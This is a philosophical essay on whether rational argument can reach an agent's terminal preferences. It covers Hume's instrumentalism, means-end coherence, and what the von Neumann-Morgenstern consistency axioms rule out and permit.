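# Whether Rational Argument Can Reach an Agent's Terminal Preferences

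## What it would mean to argue about an end

A terminal preference is a preference for something for its own sake. An instrumental preference is for something the agent wants because of what they expect it to bring about, such as a root canal to save a tooth. Philosophers also call the object of a terminal preference a final end or an ultimate end, and writers who discuss goals call it a supergoal, with subgoals below it. Many philosophers and economists hold that no terminal preference is rational or irrational taken alone, but that a set of preferences can be irrational if its members conflict with one another, with the means the agent chooses, or with what the agent would like to prefer. If they are right, rational argument can reach an agent's ends only through such conflicts.

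### Where the "why" questions stop

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man replies that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Hume thought the man could give no further reason for hating pain. The man might instead say that he needs his health for his work, which brings in money, which buys pleasure. That chain is longer, but it also ends. Hume concluded that one thing cannot be wanted for the sake of another forever, so something must be desirable "on its own account".

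The chain gives good grounds for thinking that anyone who wants anything wants at least one thing for itself. But two people can stop at different places, and it would take a further argument to show that a stopping place is beyond criticism.

A preference is terminal if the agent now wants its object for its own sake, however the preference arose. In *Irrational Desires*, the philosopher Donald Hubin (1991) imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now simply wants to turn on taps. Thirst explains how she acquired this desire, but the desire no longer depends on it. Telling her that the water is off would once have removed her desire to turn on the tap, but now it would make no difference.

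### Hume's claim and its two exceptions

The further argument comes from an earlier text, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume held that people reason either by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or by tracing causes and effects, and that neither activity moves anyone by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and someone who cares about neither a cause nor its effect gains no motive from learning that one leads to the other. Hume inferred that since reasoning alone cannot start an action, it cannot prevent one either. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion, his word for desires and emotions generally.

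Hume also argued that a passion can't be true or false because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world. A man's anger is a state he is in, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, so no truth can contradict it. He concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume allowed two exceptions. A passion may rest on a false belief, as when someone fears a thing that does not exist, or a person may misjudge cause and effect and choose means that will not achieve the end. He thought that correction works at once in both cases. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it when someone convinces him that it doesn't, though he still wants something that tastes good. Even in these cases, Hume placed the fault, strictly speaking, in the judgement and not in the passion.

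On Hume's view, a preference that involves neither mistake is not contrary to reason. A person can prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or prefer what he admits is his own lesser good to his greater, all without reasoning badly. Only the first of these preferences is selfish, and the second is absurdly generous, so the passage does not defend egoism. It does not defend indifference to right and wrong either. In the *Enquiry*, Hume held that we learn what is true and false through reason, but he attributed our sense of vice and virtue to sentiment. His follower can therefore sincerely call the man with the finger a monster, but she cannot accuse him of a failure of reasoning.

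Hubin accepts most of Hume's conclusion but thinks that the point about representation fails, because it assumes that all irrationality is ultimately irrational belief. Consider a gambler who cares only about winning, knows that each spin is independent of the last, and bets as if it weren't. His action is irrational even though his beliefs are not, and an action represents nothing. So something can be contrary to reason without being the kind of thing that is true or false. But the gambler fails by the standard of his own aim, so the example shows a gap in Hume's reasoning without giving any ground for criticising the aim itself.

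### Preference in words and symbols

Hume's examples all compare one thing with another, and so does the formal concept of preference. The usual notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out, starts from one relation and defines the other two by it:

- Weak preference, A ≽ B: the agent ranks A at least as high as B.
- Strict preference, A ≻ B: A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The agent ranks A above B.
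- Indifference, A ∼ B: A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. The agent ranks them level.

Hume's character prefers a world in ruins with his finger unscratched (W) to an intact world with his finger scratched (F), which is written W ≻ F. Someone who is indifferent between two outcomes ranks them equally, which differs from having no ranking. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza (A) would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda (B) may rank neither as at least as good as the other, so that neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds.

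The formula A ≻ B shows that an agent prefers A to B, but not why. A person may prefer a load of wood to a crate of bricks because she wants a fire, and reverse the ranking when she wants a shelter. Her preference is instrumental, but the formula would be the same if she valued wood for itself. Anyone who wants to know whether an argument has changed an end therefore has to find out separately whether the preference it changed was instrumental or terminal.

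It also matters that a preference is a state of mind, not just a pattern of behaviour. Some economists have identified what a person prefers with what she chooses or would choose, a doctrine known as revealed preference. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that nobody could then fail to act on her preferences, because whatever she did would count as what she preferred. A critic could therefore never fault her for failing to act on them.

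### Arational, irrational, arbitrary

An irrational preference is one that a critic can fault on rational grounds. An arational preference lies outside the reach of rational assessment, so that it is neither rational nor irrational, as thirst is neither true nor false. Hubin draws a finer line that is useful here. A desire to watch the late show every night may be irrational because acting on it costs the viewer things that matter more to her, but that is a complaint about the desire's effects. A desire is *intrinsically* irrational only if the fault depends on nothing outside it, including the agent's other desires and her beliefs. Hume's followers deny that any desire is irrational in that way. (Hubin sets aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy, which nobody in this dispute is defending.)

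The word "arbitrary" is more confusing, because people use it to mean at least three things. A preference may be *groundless*, meaning nobody can give a reason for it. It may be *interchangeable*, meaning anything else would have done as well, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. Or it may be *disposable*, meaning the agent could drop it at will.

Terminal preferences are groundless almost by definition. Hubin says that we can examine the causes, content and consequences of a basic desire, but not the reasons for it, because there are none. This is as true of ordinary ends as of odd ones. He uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a person who wants a saucer of mud for its own sake. Most people cannot put themselves in that person's place, whereas everyone understands wanting to avoid pain, and human physiology explains why. But explaining a desire does not justify it, and neither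 of these desires has a justification.

A terminal preference can be arational and groundless even though the agent holds it firmly and could not exchange it for another. A father may want his daughter to flourish for her own sake. He can give no reason beyond the wish itself, yet he would not accept another child's flourishing as just as good. The shopper is indifferent between her tins (A ∼ B), while the father strongly prefers his own daughter's flourishing (A ≻ B). He also could not stop caring by deciding to. Hume listed "kindness to children" among the instincts implanted in human nature, along with benevolence, resentment and the love of life, and he held that only another impulse can oppose such an impulse.

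Critics of the Humean view object that it leaves basic desires groundless. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper supposes that her most urgent desire is to spend her evenings howling at the moon. She argues that having this desire does not show that it is non-arbitrary from the standpoint of rational justification, and that any criterion that could show this must be independent of the desires people happen to have. Hubin replies to arguments of this type by asking which standpoint is meant. It may be morally arbitrary that a pain is mine and not yours, but it is not arbitrary from the standpoint of prudence, and certainly not from that of my own desires. Someone can make up an outside standard that condemns any given set of desires, so the critic has to show that rationality requires everyone to adopt hers. She also has to name a sense of "reason" in which ordinary people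 have reasons for their basic desires and the howler has none.

That reply does not end the dispute, since a critic may still produce such a standard. But it shifts the burden of proof to her and clarifies what she would have to produce.

### Three positions

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) introduced the labels still used for two of the positions. An extreme Humean says that no preference is irrational, so any pattern of preferences is permitted. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational but holds that some combinations are, because preferences must meet two kinds of constraint. First, preferences about means must fit preferences about ends. Someone who prefers the result of one action to the result of another, and does not care about the actions themselves, must not prefer the action whose result they like less. Second, preferences must be consistent with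 each other. For instance, they must be transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

An anti-Humean holds that some preferences are irrational even in isolation. Mamou (2018) remarks in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* that anti-Humeans disagree about which ones. Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable and must become one of the other two. Mamou disputes this charge, which belongs with the discussion of the consistency axioms.

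The moderate position is a refined form of instrumentalism, which Fehige (2001) defines in *Instrumentalism* as the doctrine that the choice of means can be more or less rational but ends cannot. His motto for it is *De finibus non est disputandum* (there is no disputing about ends). He cautions that the doctrine's force depends on what counts as an end. On his own account, roughly, a thing is dear to a person only if she would be pleased when she pictured it fully and vividly. If a man says he wants fame but would not be pleased when he pictured it this way, then fame is not one of his ends. Showing him this corrects his list of ends without calling any end irrational.

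Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, calls Humeanism "the theory to beat" and finds that some form of it underlies most theories of rationality in the social sciences and in decision theory, the formal study of choice. He grants that its popularity among social scientists may have little to do with serious scrutiny. He also separates two Humean claims. The first is that a reason for an end is also a reason for the means to it, which he thinks nearly everyone should accept. The second is that all reasons for acting come ultimately from what the agent happens to desire or value. Anti-Humeans can accept the first claim, so the dispute is over the second.

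### Arguing against an end, and arguing about all of them

One way to try to change another person's ends is to argue that a particular end is bad. Derek Parfit held that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and a friend of the moon-howler could say this about his howling. But this argument needs a premise about what is worth wanting, and the howler can reject it. Hubin calls Parfit's principle a bald assertion.

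Or she can offer a meta-argument about what any acceptable set of preferences must be like, without favouring a particular end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives a simple example. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She takes A to a dealer, who sells her C for it, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents poorer. Philosophers disagree about how much this proves. But it is an unusual form of persuasion, because the dealer's trick works whatever is printed on the stamps. The collector only has to mind losing money for nothing, whether or not she accepts anyone else's view of which stamp is best.

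She can make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of the three, and the argument doesn't determine which. Depending on which she reverses, A, B or C will rank highest.

Transitivity can rule out nearly all patterns of preference without ruling out any item as the first choice. If an agent has a strict preference between every pair of items, three items allow eight patterns, of which six are transitive and two are circular. Ten items form 45 pairs and allow about 35 trillion patterns, of which only 3,628,800, or roughly one in ten million, are transitive. Each item, even the end of the world if it is one of the ten, comes first in 362,880 of those transitive rankings.

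Any argument about ends therefore raises two questions. The first is what it can make an agent give up: a false belief, a useless means, one member of an inconsistent set (and who chooses which), or an end that the agent holds consistently and with full awareness of what it involves. The second is how much latitude it leaves, meaning the range of value systems still allowed once the agent has accepted the constraint. An argument can require an agent to give something up and still leave wide latitude. The stamp collector, for example, has to change her mind about something, but she can still like any of the stamps best.

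## Deriving preferences about means from preferences about ends

An archivist has to rescue her library's manuscripts from a flood, and she cares only how many survive. Plan A is to send them away in a lorry, which will save 100 manuscripts if it gets through and none if it doesn't. She thinks the lorry has a 0.6 chance of getting through. Plan B is to carry them up to the attic, which has room for 70 and a 0.9 chance of staying dry. If water reaches the attic, she will lose them all. She doesn't care about either plan in itself, so her preference between them has to come from what she wants and what she believes each plan will do.

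The standard rule for deriving it is to take each outcome the means might lead to, multiply its value to the agent by its probability given the means, and add up the results:

V(M) = Σ P(O | M) × U(O)

Here M is the means, O stands for each possible outcome in turn, and P(O | M) is the probability of O if the agent takes M. U(O) is the terminal utility of O, a measure of how much the agent wants O for its own sake. If the archivist's utility is the number of survivors, plan A is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 and plan B is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63, so she should prefer B. Then she learns that the road is clearer than she thought and raises her estimate of the lorry's chances to 0.7. Plan A is now worth 70, so her preference reverses even though her end has not changed. Any estimate above 0.63 would have reversed it.

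So once two people agree on the ends in enough detail, a dispute about means can only be a dispute about fact or calculation. The detail matters because the archivist might care only about the number of survivors and still think that the first few dozen matter more than the last. Suppose her utility is the square root of the number saved. Even with the lorry's chances at 0.7, plan A is then worth 7 and plan B about 7.5, and she will stay with B unless A's chances rise above about 0.75. A colleague who counts every manuscript equally could agree with her about the lorry's chances and still disagree about the plan, because they want slightly different things.

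### What outcomes are worth and what actions are worth

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, uses the same rule to distinguish wanting an outcome from wanting to take an action. A man wants to save his sister's life, and he wants to give her penicillin. Her survival has a utility of 1 for him and her death 0. If she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, which are different kinds of quantity even though both are numbers.

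Yudkowsky applies this distinction to a familiar argument that everyone is selfish. A philosopher claims that a mother looks after her son only because believing he is well makes her happy. Someone objects that a mother might die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. But his original claim was about which outcomes she wants, and his answer is only about how she ranked her actions. Any agent that follows the rule picks the action with the highest expected utility, whatever its ends are, so his answer gives the mother no reason to think that her son's welfare is a means to her own peace of mind.

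A terminal preference can also be outweighed by another without becoming instrumental. If curing his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the man would withhold the penicillin, but he would still want her to live for her own sake. He rejects the combined outcome, in which she recovers and the Earth is destroyed.

### Subgoals that have lost their purpose

The formula goes from actions to final outcomes, with no subgoals in between. Yudkowsky explains that agents use subgoals to save work. Nobody can calculate the results of every possible sequence of actions, so when one state reliably leads to what an agent wants, the agent can aim for that state first. Someone who wants chocolate from the supermarket aims to get into his car. If he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he puts his car keys down. He would also never rip the car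 door off with a steam shovel to get in, because that would achieve the subgoal without getting him any chocolate.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a work on how to design a benevolent AI, describes a goal system that calculates these derived preferences exactly. Each subgoal inherits its desirability from the goals it is likely to bring about, and ultimately from a supergoal. In Yudkowsky's example, one goal has a desirability of 14.81, so an event with an 83% chance of leading to it has a desirability of 12.29. When a change elsewhere lowers the first figure to 10.06, the second falls to 8.35, without anyone having to argue against the event separately. Yudkowsky adds that an agent with enough computing power could do without subgoals and judge every action directly by its expected effect on its supergoals.

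People are less systematic, and may keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its end. Suppose the archivist has campaigned for years for a flood barrier around the library, and then the manuscripts are moved permanently to another city. The barrier is now worth nothing to her. If she keeps campaigning out of habit, she is making a mistake by her own standard, and reminding her what the barrier was for should be enough to stop her.

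A means that no longer serves its end keeps some value if the person also values it for itself. Say a bookbinder values a day of repairs at 25, of which 20 is for the manuscripts he saves and 5 is for the pleasure of the work. If there are no more manuscripts to save, the value falls only to 5, so he makes no mistake by doing repairs on a free afternoon. A means can even become an end altogether, as it did for Hubin's woman who just wants to turn on taps. An observer may find it hard to tell an outdated subgoal from a new end. Yudkowsky suggests asking people what they would do in imagined cases where the means no longer serves its purpose, though he warns that a badly chosen case can mislead them.

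Some rules look purposeless on a given day but are still worth following. Yudkowsky's example is someone who always leaves for the airport 30 minutes early, even when she expects no delays. She cannot foresee everything that might hold her up, and missing the flight would be far worse for her than losing half an hour. A critic who claims that her rule has lost its purpose would have to show that it fails over many trips.

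*Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism* (Krautwurm and Wichardt, 2025) builds a similar hierarchy into an economic model. In its example, a man called Alfons wants a long and healthy life but can't work out how much one salad contributes to it. He therefore adopts the instrumental goal of eating healthily, and his everyday preferences follow from goals like this one. This shortcut sometimes fails, as when he eats fast food to fit in with his friends, or takes the cake in a cafeteria because he is hungry and the salad is less prominent. Krautwurm and Wichardt argue that someone who moves the salad forward can help Alfons by his own standards, without disputing any of his terminal goals. But that person has to infer those goals from how Alfons behaves over a long period, and may get them wrong.

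### Opposed ends can recommend the same means

One source of error is that people with different ends often do the same thing. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants a wet sponge and knows that water makes sponges wet, so it puts the sponge in water. A mind that wants a burnt sponge and believes that water burns sponges does the same.

The second mind has a false belief, but the same thing can happen when everyone's beliefs are true. An arsonist who wants to burn the manuscripts needs the key to the storeroom just as much as the archivist does. If both are equally likely to ask for the key, the request is no evidence of which end the person has. The same is true of any subgoal that serves almost every end, which may include keeping one's present goals from being changed. Agreement on a subgoal is evidence of a shared end only if people with other ends would have been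 less likely to adopt it. Buying acid-free storage boxes, for example, is evidence that someone wants to preserve the manuscripts, because an arsonist would be less likely to buy them.

People can also share an end and disagree about the means. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where the Dexters want everyone to drive on the right and the Sinisters want everyone to drive on the left. Both groups want fewer accidents, so a good traffic study could settle the dispute, although he expects the inhabitants would call it a moral issue and side with their own faction.

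Real disputes are harder to sort into disagreements about means and disagreements about ends. Two people who disagree about banning guns may both want less crime and differ only over whether a ban would reduce it. But as Yudkowsky points out in the 2007 essay, reducing crime is itself a means, wanted mainly for the sake of people's lives and happiness, and the opponent of the ban may also value freedom for its own sake. She could then accept all of the other side's evidence about crime and still oppose the ban.

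### Take the means, or give up the end

The agents discussed so far have acted in line with their ends and beliefs. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines an agent who doesn't. She has resolved to buy a car and knows she can't buy it without making an offer, but she has no intention of making one. She has gone wrong in some way, whether or not the car is worth buying.

Philosophers call this means-end incoherence. They usually define it for intentions and for means that the agent believes to be necessary, so the archivist is not incoherent in this sense if she rejects the lorry and uses the attic. There are two main ways to state the demand that the car buyer violates:

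- Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, then rationality requires you to intend that means.
- Wide scope: rationality requires you not to combine that intention and that belief with a failure to intend the means.

On the narrow-scope reading, the car buyer must intend to make an offer. On the wide-scope reading, she could instead give up on the car, or stop believing that she has to make an offer to get it.

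The main objection to the narrow-scope reading concerns people with terrible ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires him to intend the killing. If people ought to do what rationality requires, he ought to intend it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, because he seems to have created an obligation to plan a murder just by adopting an aim. On the wide-scope reading, it follows only that he ought to do one of three things: give up the aim, revise his belief or intend the killing.

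A Humean, who holds that all reasons come from what the agent wants, might accept that the man has a reason to kill his rival. But the narrow-scope rule can give the wrong answer even by Humean standards, and in cases that involve no wickedness. The same article describes a man who wants health more than anything else but intends, out of habit, to have a smoke, which he can do only by lighting up. Under the narrow-scope rule, he ought to intend to light up, but judged by his own strongest desire, he ought to drop the intention to smoke. So a Humean also has grounds for preferring the wide-scope rule. Under that rule, if a critic shows someone what his end would require, that person may either take the means or abandon the end, and on the Humean view he can choose between these only by consulting his other preferences.

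Raz thinks that the wide-scope reading does not avoid bootstrapping. If the man has a reason to satisfy an either-or requirement, he has a reason to do anything that would satisfy it, including intending the killing. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) defends the wide-scope view against Raz. One way to resist Raz's argument is to deny that a reason for an end is always a reason for every means to it. Someone with a reason to relieve his hunger could do so by killing himself, but it is odd to say that this gives him any reason to kill himself. Others answer that he does have such a reason, but it is so heavily outweighed that nobody would mention it.

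The wide-scope rule also has a problem if the man is psychologically unable to give up his aim or his belief, because he can then satisfy it only by intending the killing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), Michael Bratman replies that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself, and that this reason lapses when they cannot change their attitudes. The article also describes keeping the narrow-scope rule by denying, as Niko Kolodny does, that people always have a reason to do what coherence requires. The would-be killer could then be incoherent for not planning a murder, but it would not follow that he ought to plan one. So the bootstrapping objection refutes the narrow-scope rule only if coherence has authority over what people ought to do, and anyone who thinks it does has to explain where that authority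 comes from.

### Why the demand cannot be one more desire

In *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997), the philosopher James Dreier argues that people's desire to take the means to their ends can't come from another desire, the desire to achieve those ends, although that is an obvious suggestion for a Humean. He takes the form of his argument from a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

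In Carroll's dialogue, a Tortoise accepts two premises about the sides of a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept another premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can add premises forever without getting any further, because the Tortoise won't infer anything from the premises he has.

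The car buyer can be stubborn in the same way. She wants the car and believes that making an offer would get it, yet she is not moved to make one. Suppose we give her a new desire, to take the means to her ends. Making an offer would then satisfy both desires. But wanting something does not move her to take the means to it, so the new desire does not move her either. A third desire, to do what would satisfy the second, would fail for the same reason. She lacks the tendency to act on her desires, and giving her more desires cannot supply it.

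Dreier concludes that the rule connecting means to ends has a special status, since nobody could give a person who did not follow it at all a reason to do anything. This is a problem for a Humean who says that every rational demand depends on a desire, because this one doesn't. Rationalists ask why there should not be other such demands, including moral ones. Dreier's argument suggests that people need the means-end rule in order to act on any reason, and that rationalists would have to show the same of a moral rule.

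*Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2009) avoids the problem by denying that there is a general norm of this kind. Finlay argues that we would have to be able to reasonably expect agents to follow such a norm, and that they would also have to be able to violate it. He finds no version that meets both conditions. He proposes instead that each desire for an end brings its own requirement to pursue the means.

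The regress argument is also weaker than it may seem. It shows that the demand for coherence is not just another end, but a sceptic can agree, say that coherence is a capacity she exercises on the ends she has, and ask why she should exercise it. Peter Railton thinks that she already exercises it by asking, because she is wondering whether being rational would serve her ends. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who has a capacity can still ask what justifies using it.

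### Is there a separate norm for means?

Raz doubts that means-end rationality is a distinct kind of rationality. He separates reasons for taking means from the ends people actually have. Annabel cares only about her career, and feeding her two-year-old is not one of her ends, but she still has a reason to feed him and therefore a reason to buy food. Conversely, a man's aim of killing an innocent person doesn't give him a reason to buy poison. On this view, the car buyer's fault can't be that she ignores a reason her end has given her. Raz thinks her capacity to act on her decisions is malfunctioning, and that this is a defect even if she is lucky and the car turns out to be bad.

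One objection is that the car buyer seems obliged to change their mind once someone points out the incoherence, whereas a malfunction such as poor eyesight does not require a change of mind.

Raz then argues that people can fail in the same way in adopting ends as in taking means. One teacher believes that he ought to care how well he teaches, but he doesn't care. Another cares, and believes that teaching well requires him to write detailed comments on his students' essays, but he doesn't write them. Both are weak-willed, and Raz thinks that they fall short of the same standard, although only the second has failed to take the means to an end he already has. A chronic ditherer may likewise put off adopting an end or pursuing it. If Raz is right, rationality governs more than the choice of means.

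A Humean can accept much of this. The first teacher believes that he ought to care about his teaching, so his indifference conflicts with his own judgement. Without that belief, there would be no conflict. Raz could still criticise the teacher, because Raz assumes from the start that valuable things give everyone reasons, whatever their ends. The Humean denies this assumption, and the example of the weak-willed teacher does not prove it.

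## What the consistency axioms rule out and what they permit

An archivist who values every saved manuscript equally will sometimes choose a different plan from one who values an outcome by the square root of the number saved. A moderate Humean has to explain where these values come from without assuming that some outcomes really are better than others. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that they can be derived from preferences alone. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, an observer can assign numbers, called utilities, to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

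Many decision theorists also treat these axioms as requirements of rationality. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes decision theory of this kind as a worked-out version of the moderate Humean view, because it prohibits only inconsistent sets of preferences. We can therefore find out how much a moderate Humean can demand by looking at what the axioms exclude.

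### Four axioms

The axioms apply to lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several outcomes. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The notation pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there is some probability p, above 0 and below 1, at which the agent is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.
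- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for any C and any p above 0.

A person who cannot rank the loss of the pyramids against the extinction of the giant panda violates Completeness. Ranking the two as equally bad would not violate it.

Transitivity is easy to accept for strict preferences, but it is more demanding when applied to indifference. Given a long row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, someone who can't taste the difference one grain makes may be indifferent between each cup and its neighbour. Transitivity then requires her to be indifferent between the unsweetened coffee at one end and the syrup at the other.

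Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a woman prefers an easy life in which she never lies (A) to a hard life in which she never lies (B), and prefers both to a life in which she tells one lie (C). She thinks that no amount of comfort could justify even a tiny risk of lying. She therefore prefers B to pA + (1 − p)C for every p below 1, and no value of p makes her indifferent between the two, which violates continuity. The axiom permits her to mind a lie a million times more than a life of hardship, but not infinitely more.

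Independence means that if two lotteries share a possibility, it makes no difference to how the agent should rank them. If a diner prefers tiramisu to cannoli, he should also prefer a one-in-ten chance of tiramisu, and otherwise coffee, to a one-in-ten chance of cannoli, and otherwise coffee. *Why MEU?*, a chapter of Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, describes a harder case, which it credits to Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather give it to Ben (B) than to Abbie (A), but she likes tossing a fair coin better than either, because it is fairer. Since she ranks B at least as high as A, Independence requires that

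½B + ½B ≽ ½A + ½B

The lottery on the left gives Ben the treat whatever happens, and the one on the right is the coin toss. So she ought to rank giving the treat to Ben at least as high as tossing the coin, and she doesn't. (Treating ½B + ½B as simply B takes a further assumption, which the chapter lists as a fifth axiom, Reduction: only the final probabilities of the outcomes matter. Many people also violate Independence in a pair of choices that the economist Allais devised.)

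*Why MEU?* says it is absurd to call the mother irrational for valuing fairness. So either the axiom is wrong or the description "Ben gets the treat" leaves out something she cares about.

### What the theorem proves

According to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function U, giving each outcome a number, such that for any two lotteries L and M:

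L ≽ M exactly when Σ P(O | L) × U(O) ≥ Σ P(O | M) × U(O)

To construct U, an observer gives the agent's best outcome the number 1 and her worst the number 0. For any outcome in between, Continuity guarantees a probability p at which she is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the utility of the outcome. Suppose the archivist could save 70 of her 100 manuscripts for certain, or gamble on saving all of them or none. If she counts manuscripts equally, she will take the gamble once its chance of success rises above 0.70. If she values them by the square root of the number saved, the chance has to rise above about 0.84, because the square root of 70 is about 8.4 and that of 100 is 10. The observer can work out her utilities from the probability at which she switches to the gamble, even if she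 has never thought about them as numbers.

The other axioms extend this to every lottery. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of two outcomes with utilities 0.7 and 0.2. By Independence, the observer can replace each outcome with the gamble that the agent likes equally well. The result is a 0.45 chance of the best outcome and a 0.55 chance of the worst, and 0.45 is the lottery's expected utility. Any other lottery can be reduced in the same way. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, and by Transitivity the agent must rank the original lotteries in the same order as the gambles that replaced them.

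An agent's preferences determine U except for its scale and zero point. If U represents those preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Fahrenheit and Celsius likewise have different zeros and units, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. For the same reason, it is meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another, or that a utility of zero marks the point where life stops being worth living. The theorem also provides no way to compare one person's utilities with another's.

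Comparisons between differences in utility are meaningful. For the archivist whose utility is the square root of the number of manuscripts, the step from 0 manuscripts to 25 is worth as much as the step from 25 to 100 on every permitted scale. Squaring her utilities is not permitted. It would keep the outcomes in the same order but give her the utilities of someone who values every manuscript equally. She would then choose the lorry over the attic if the lorry had a 0.7 chance of getting through.

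None of this shows that anyone should obey the axioms. *Why MEU?* points out that an argument from the theorem to maximising expected utility is incomplete until someone explains why rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, which philosophers usually try to do with money pumps. An outcome has high utility for an agent because she prefers it, not the other way round.

Piper agrees in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that consistency is the only test of ends, which are "otherwise arbitrary", but she denies that an ordered set of ends is consistent in the sense philosophers normally use. In that sense, sentences are consistent if they do not contradict each other, and ends are not sentences. For example, if a stamp collector has circular preferences, "she prefers A to B", "she prefers B to C" and "she prefers C to A" can all be true together, so whatever is wrong with her preferences,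 a description of them does not contradict itself.

### Counting what is left

An agent with strict preferences among ten outcomes can prefer either outcome in each of the 45 pairs, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible patterns of preference. Only about one in ten million of these patterns is transitive.

A transitive pattern must have one outcome that she prefers to all the others. If it had none, we could start from any outcome, move to one she prefers to it, and keep moving up. With only ten outcomes, we would eventually return to one we had passed, so her preferences would form a cycle, which transitivity rules out. Any of the ten outcomes can be in first place. By the same reasoning, any of the remaining nine can be second, any of the remaining eight third, and so on, so there are 10! = 3,628,800 transitive patterns.

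| Outcomes | Pairs | Patterns of strict preference | Transitive patterns | Share that is transitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 in 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 1 in 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 20 | 190 | 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 in 6 × 10³⁸ |

As the number of outcomes grows, transitivity rules out nearly all possible patterns of preference, but the number it permits also grows. If the agent can be indifferent between outcomes, ten outcomes allow about 3 × 10²¹ patterns, of which 102,247,563 are transitive.

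The constraint looks milder if we ask how many of the 45 comparisons between ten outcomes the agent still has to make for herself. A questioner who chooses each question based on her earlier answers can work out her whole ranking with at most 22 questions. Transitivity settles the rest, but only on the basis of those answers, and it can't show that any of them was wrong.

These figures cover only the order of the outcomes. The theorem works in both directions, so any ten numbers give preferences among lotteries, and these preferences satisfy the axioms. Once the observer has set the top outcome at 1 and the bottom at 0, the other eight can take any values in between. Each of the 3,628,800 rankings is therefore compatible with infinitely many value systems, which differ in how much risk the agent would accept for each outcome.

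Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, describe how economists came to accept this. Earlier writers expected reason to determine what people should aspire to, but twentieth-century economists considered an agent rational with more or less any utility function. Economists sometimes add mathematical conditions on utility functions, but Gilboa and his co-authors observe that these restrict the form of preferences and not their content. Such conditions could never imply, for instance, that failing to save for retirement is irrational.

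### Relabelling and reversing

The axioms permit a large number of value systems, and a short argument shows that not all of them rank survival above destruction.

The four axioms apply in the same way whatever the outcomes are. If someone's preferences satisfy them and he would rather have a scratched finger than see the world destroyed, we can exchange "my finger is scratched" and "the world is destroyed" everywhere in his preferences, including inside lotteries. The two outcomes swap utilities, nothing else changes, and the new preferences still satisfy the axioms. The axioms therefore permit the preferences of Hume's character, who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched.

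Reversing all of an agent's preferences at once also preserves consistency. Wherever she had A ≽ B, let her have B ≽ A:

- She could rank every pair before, and she still can.
- If she ranked A over B over C, she now ranks C over B over A, and Transitivity holds in that direction.
- Any outcome that lay between two others still does, and the same probability still makes her indifferent.
- Mixing two lotteries with a third still leaves their order alone.

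Reversing all of an agent's preferences replaces its utility function U with −U. This is a real change of values, because a change of scale must multiply U by a positive number.

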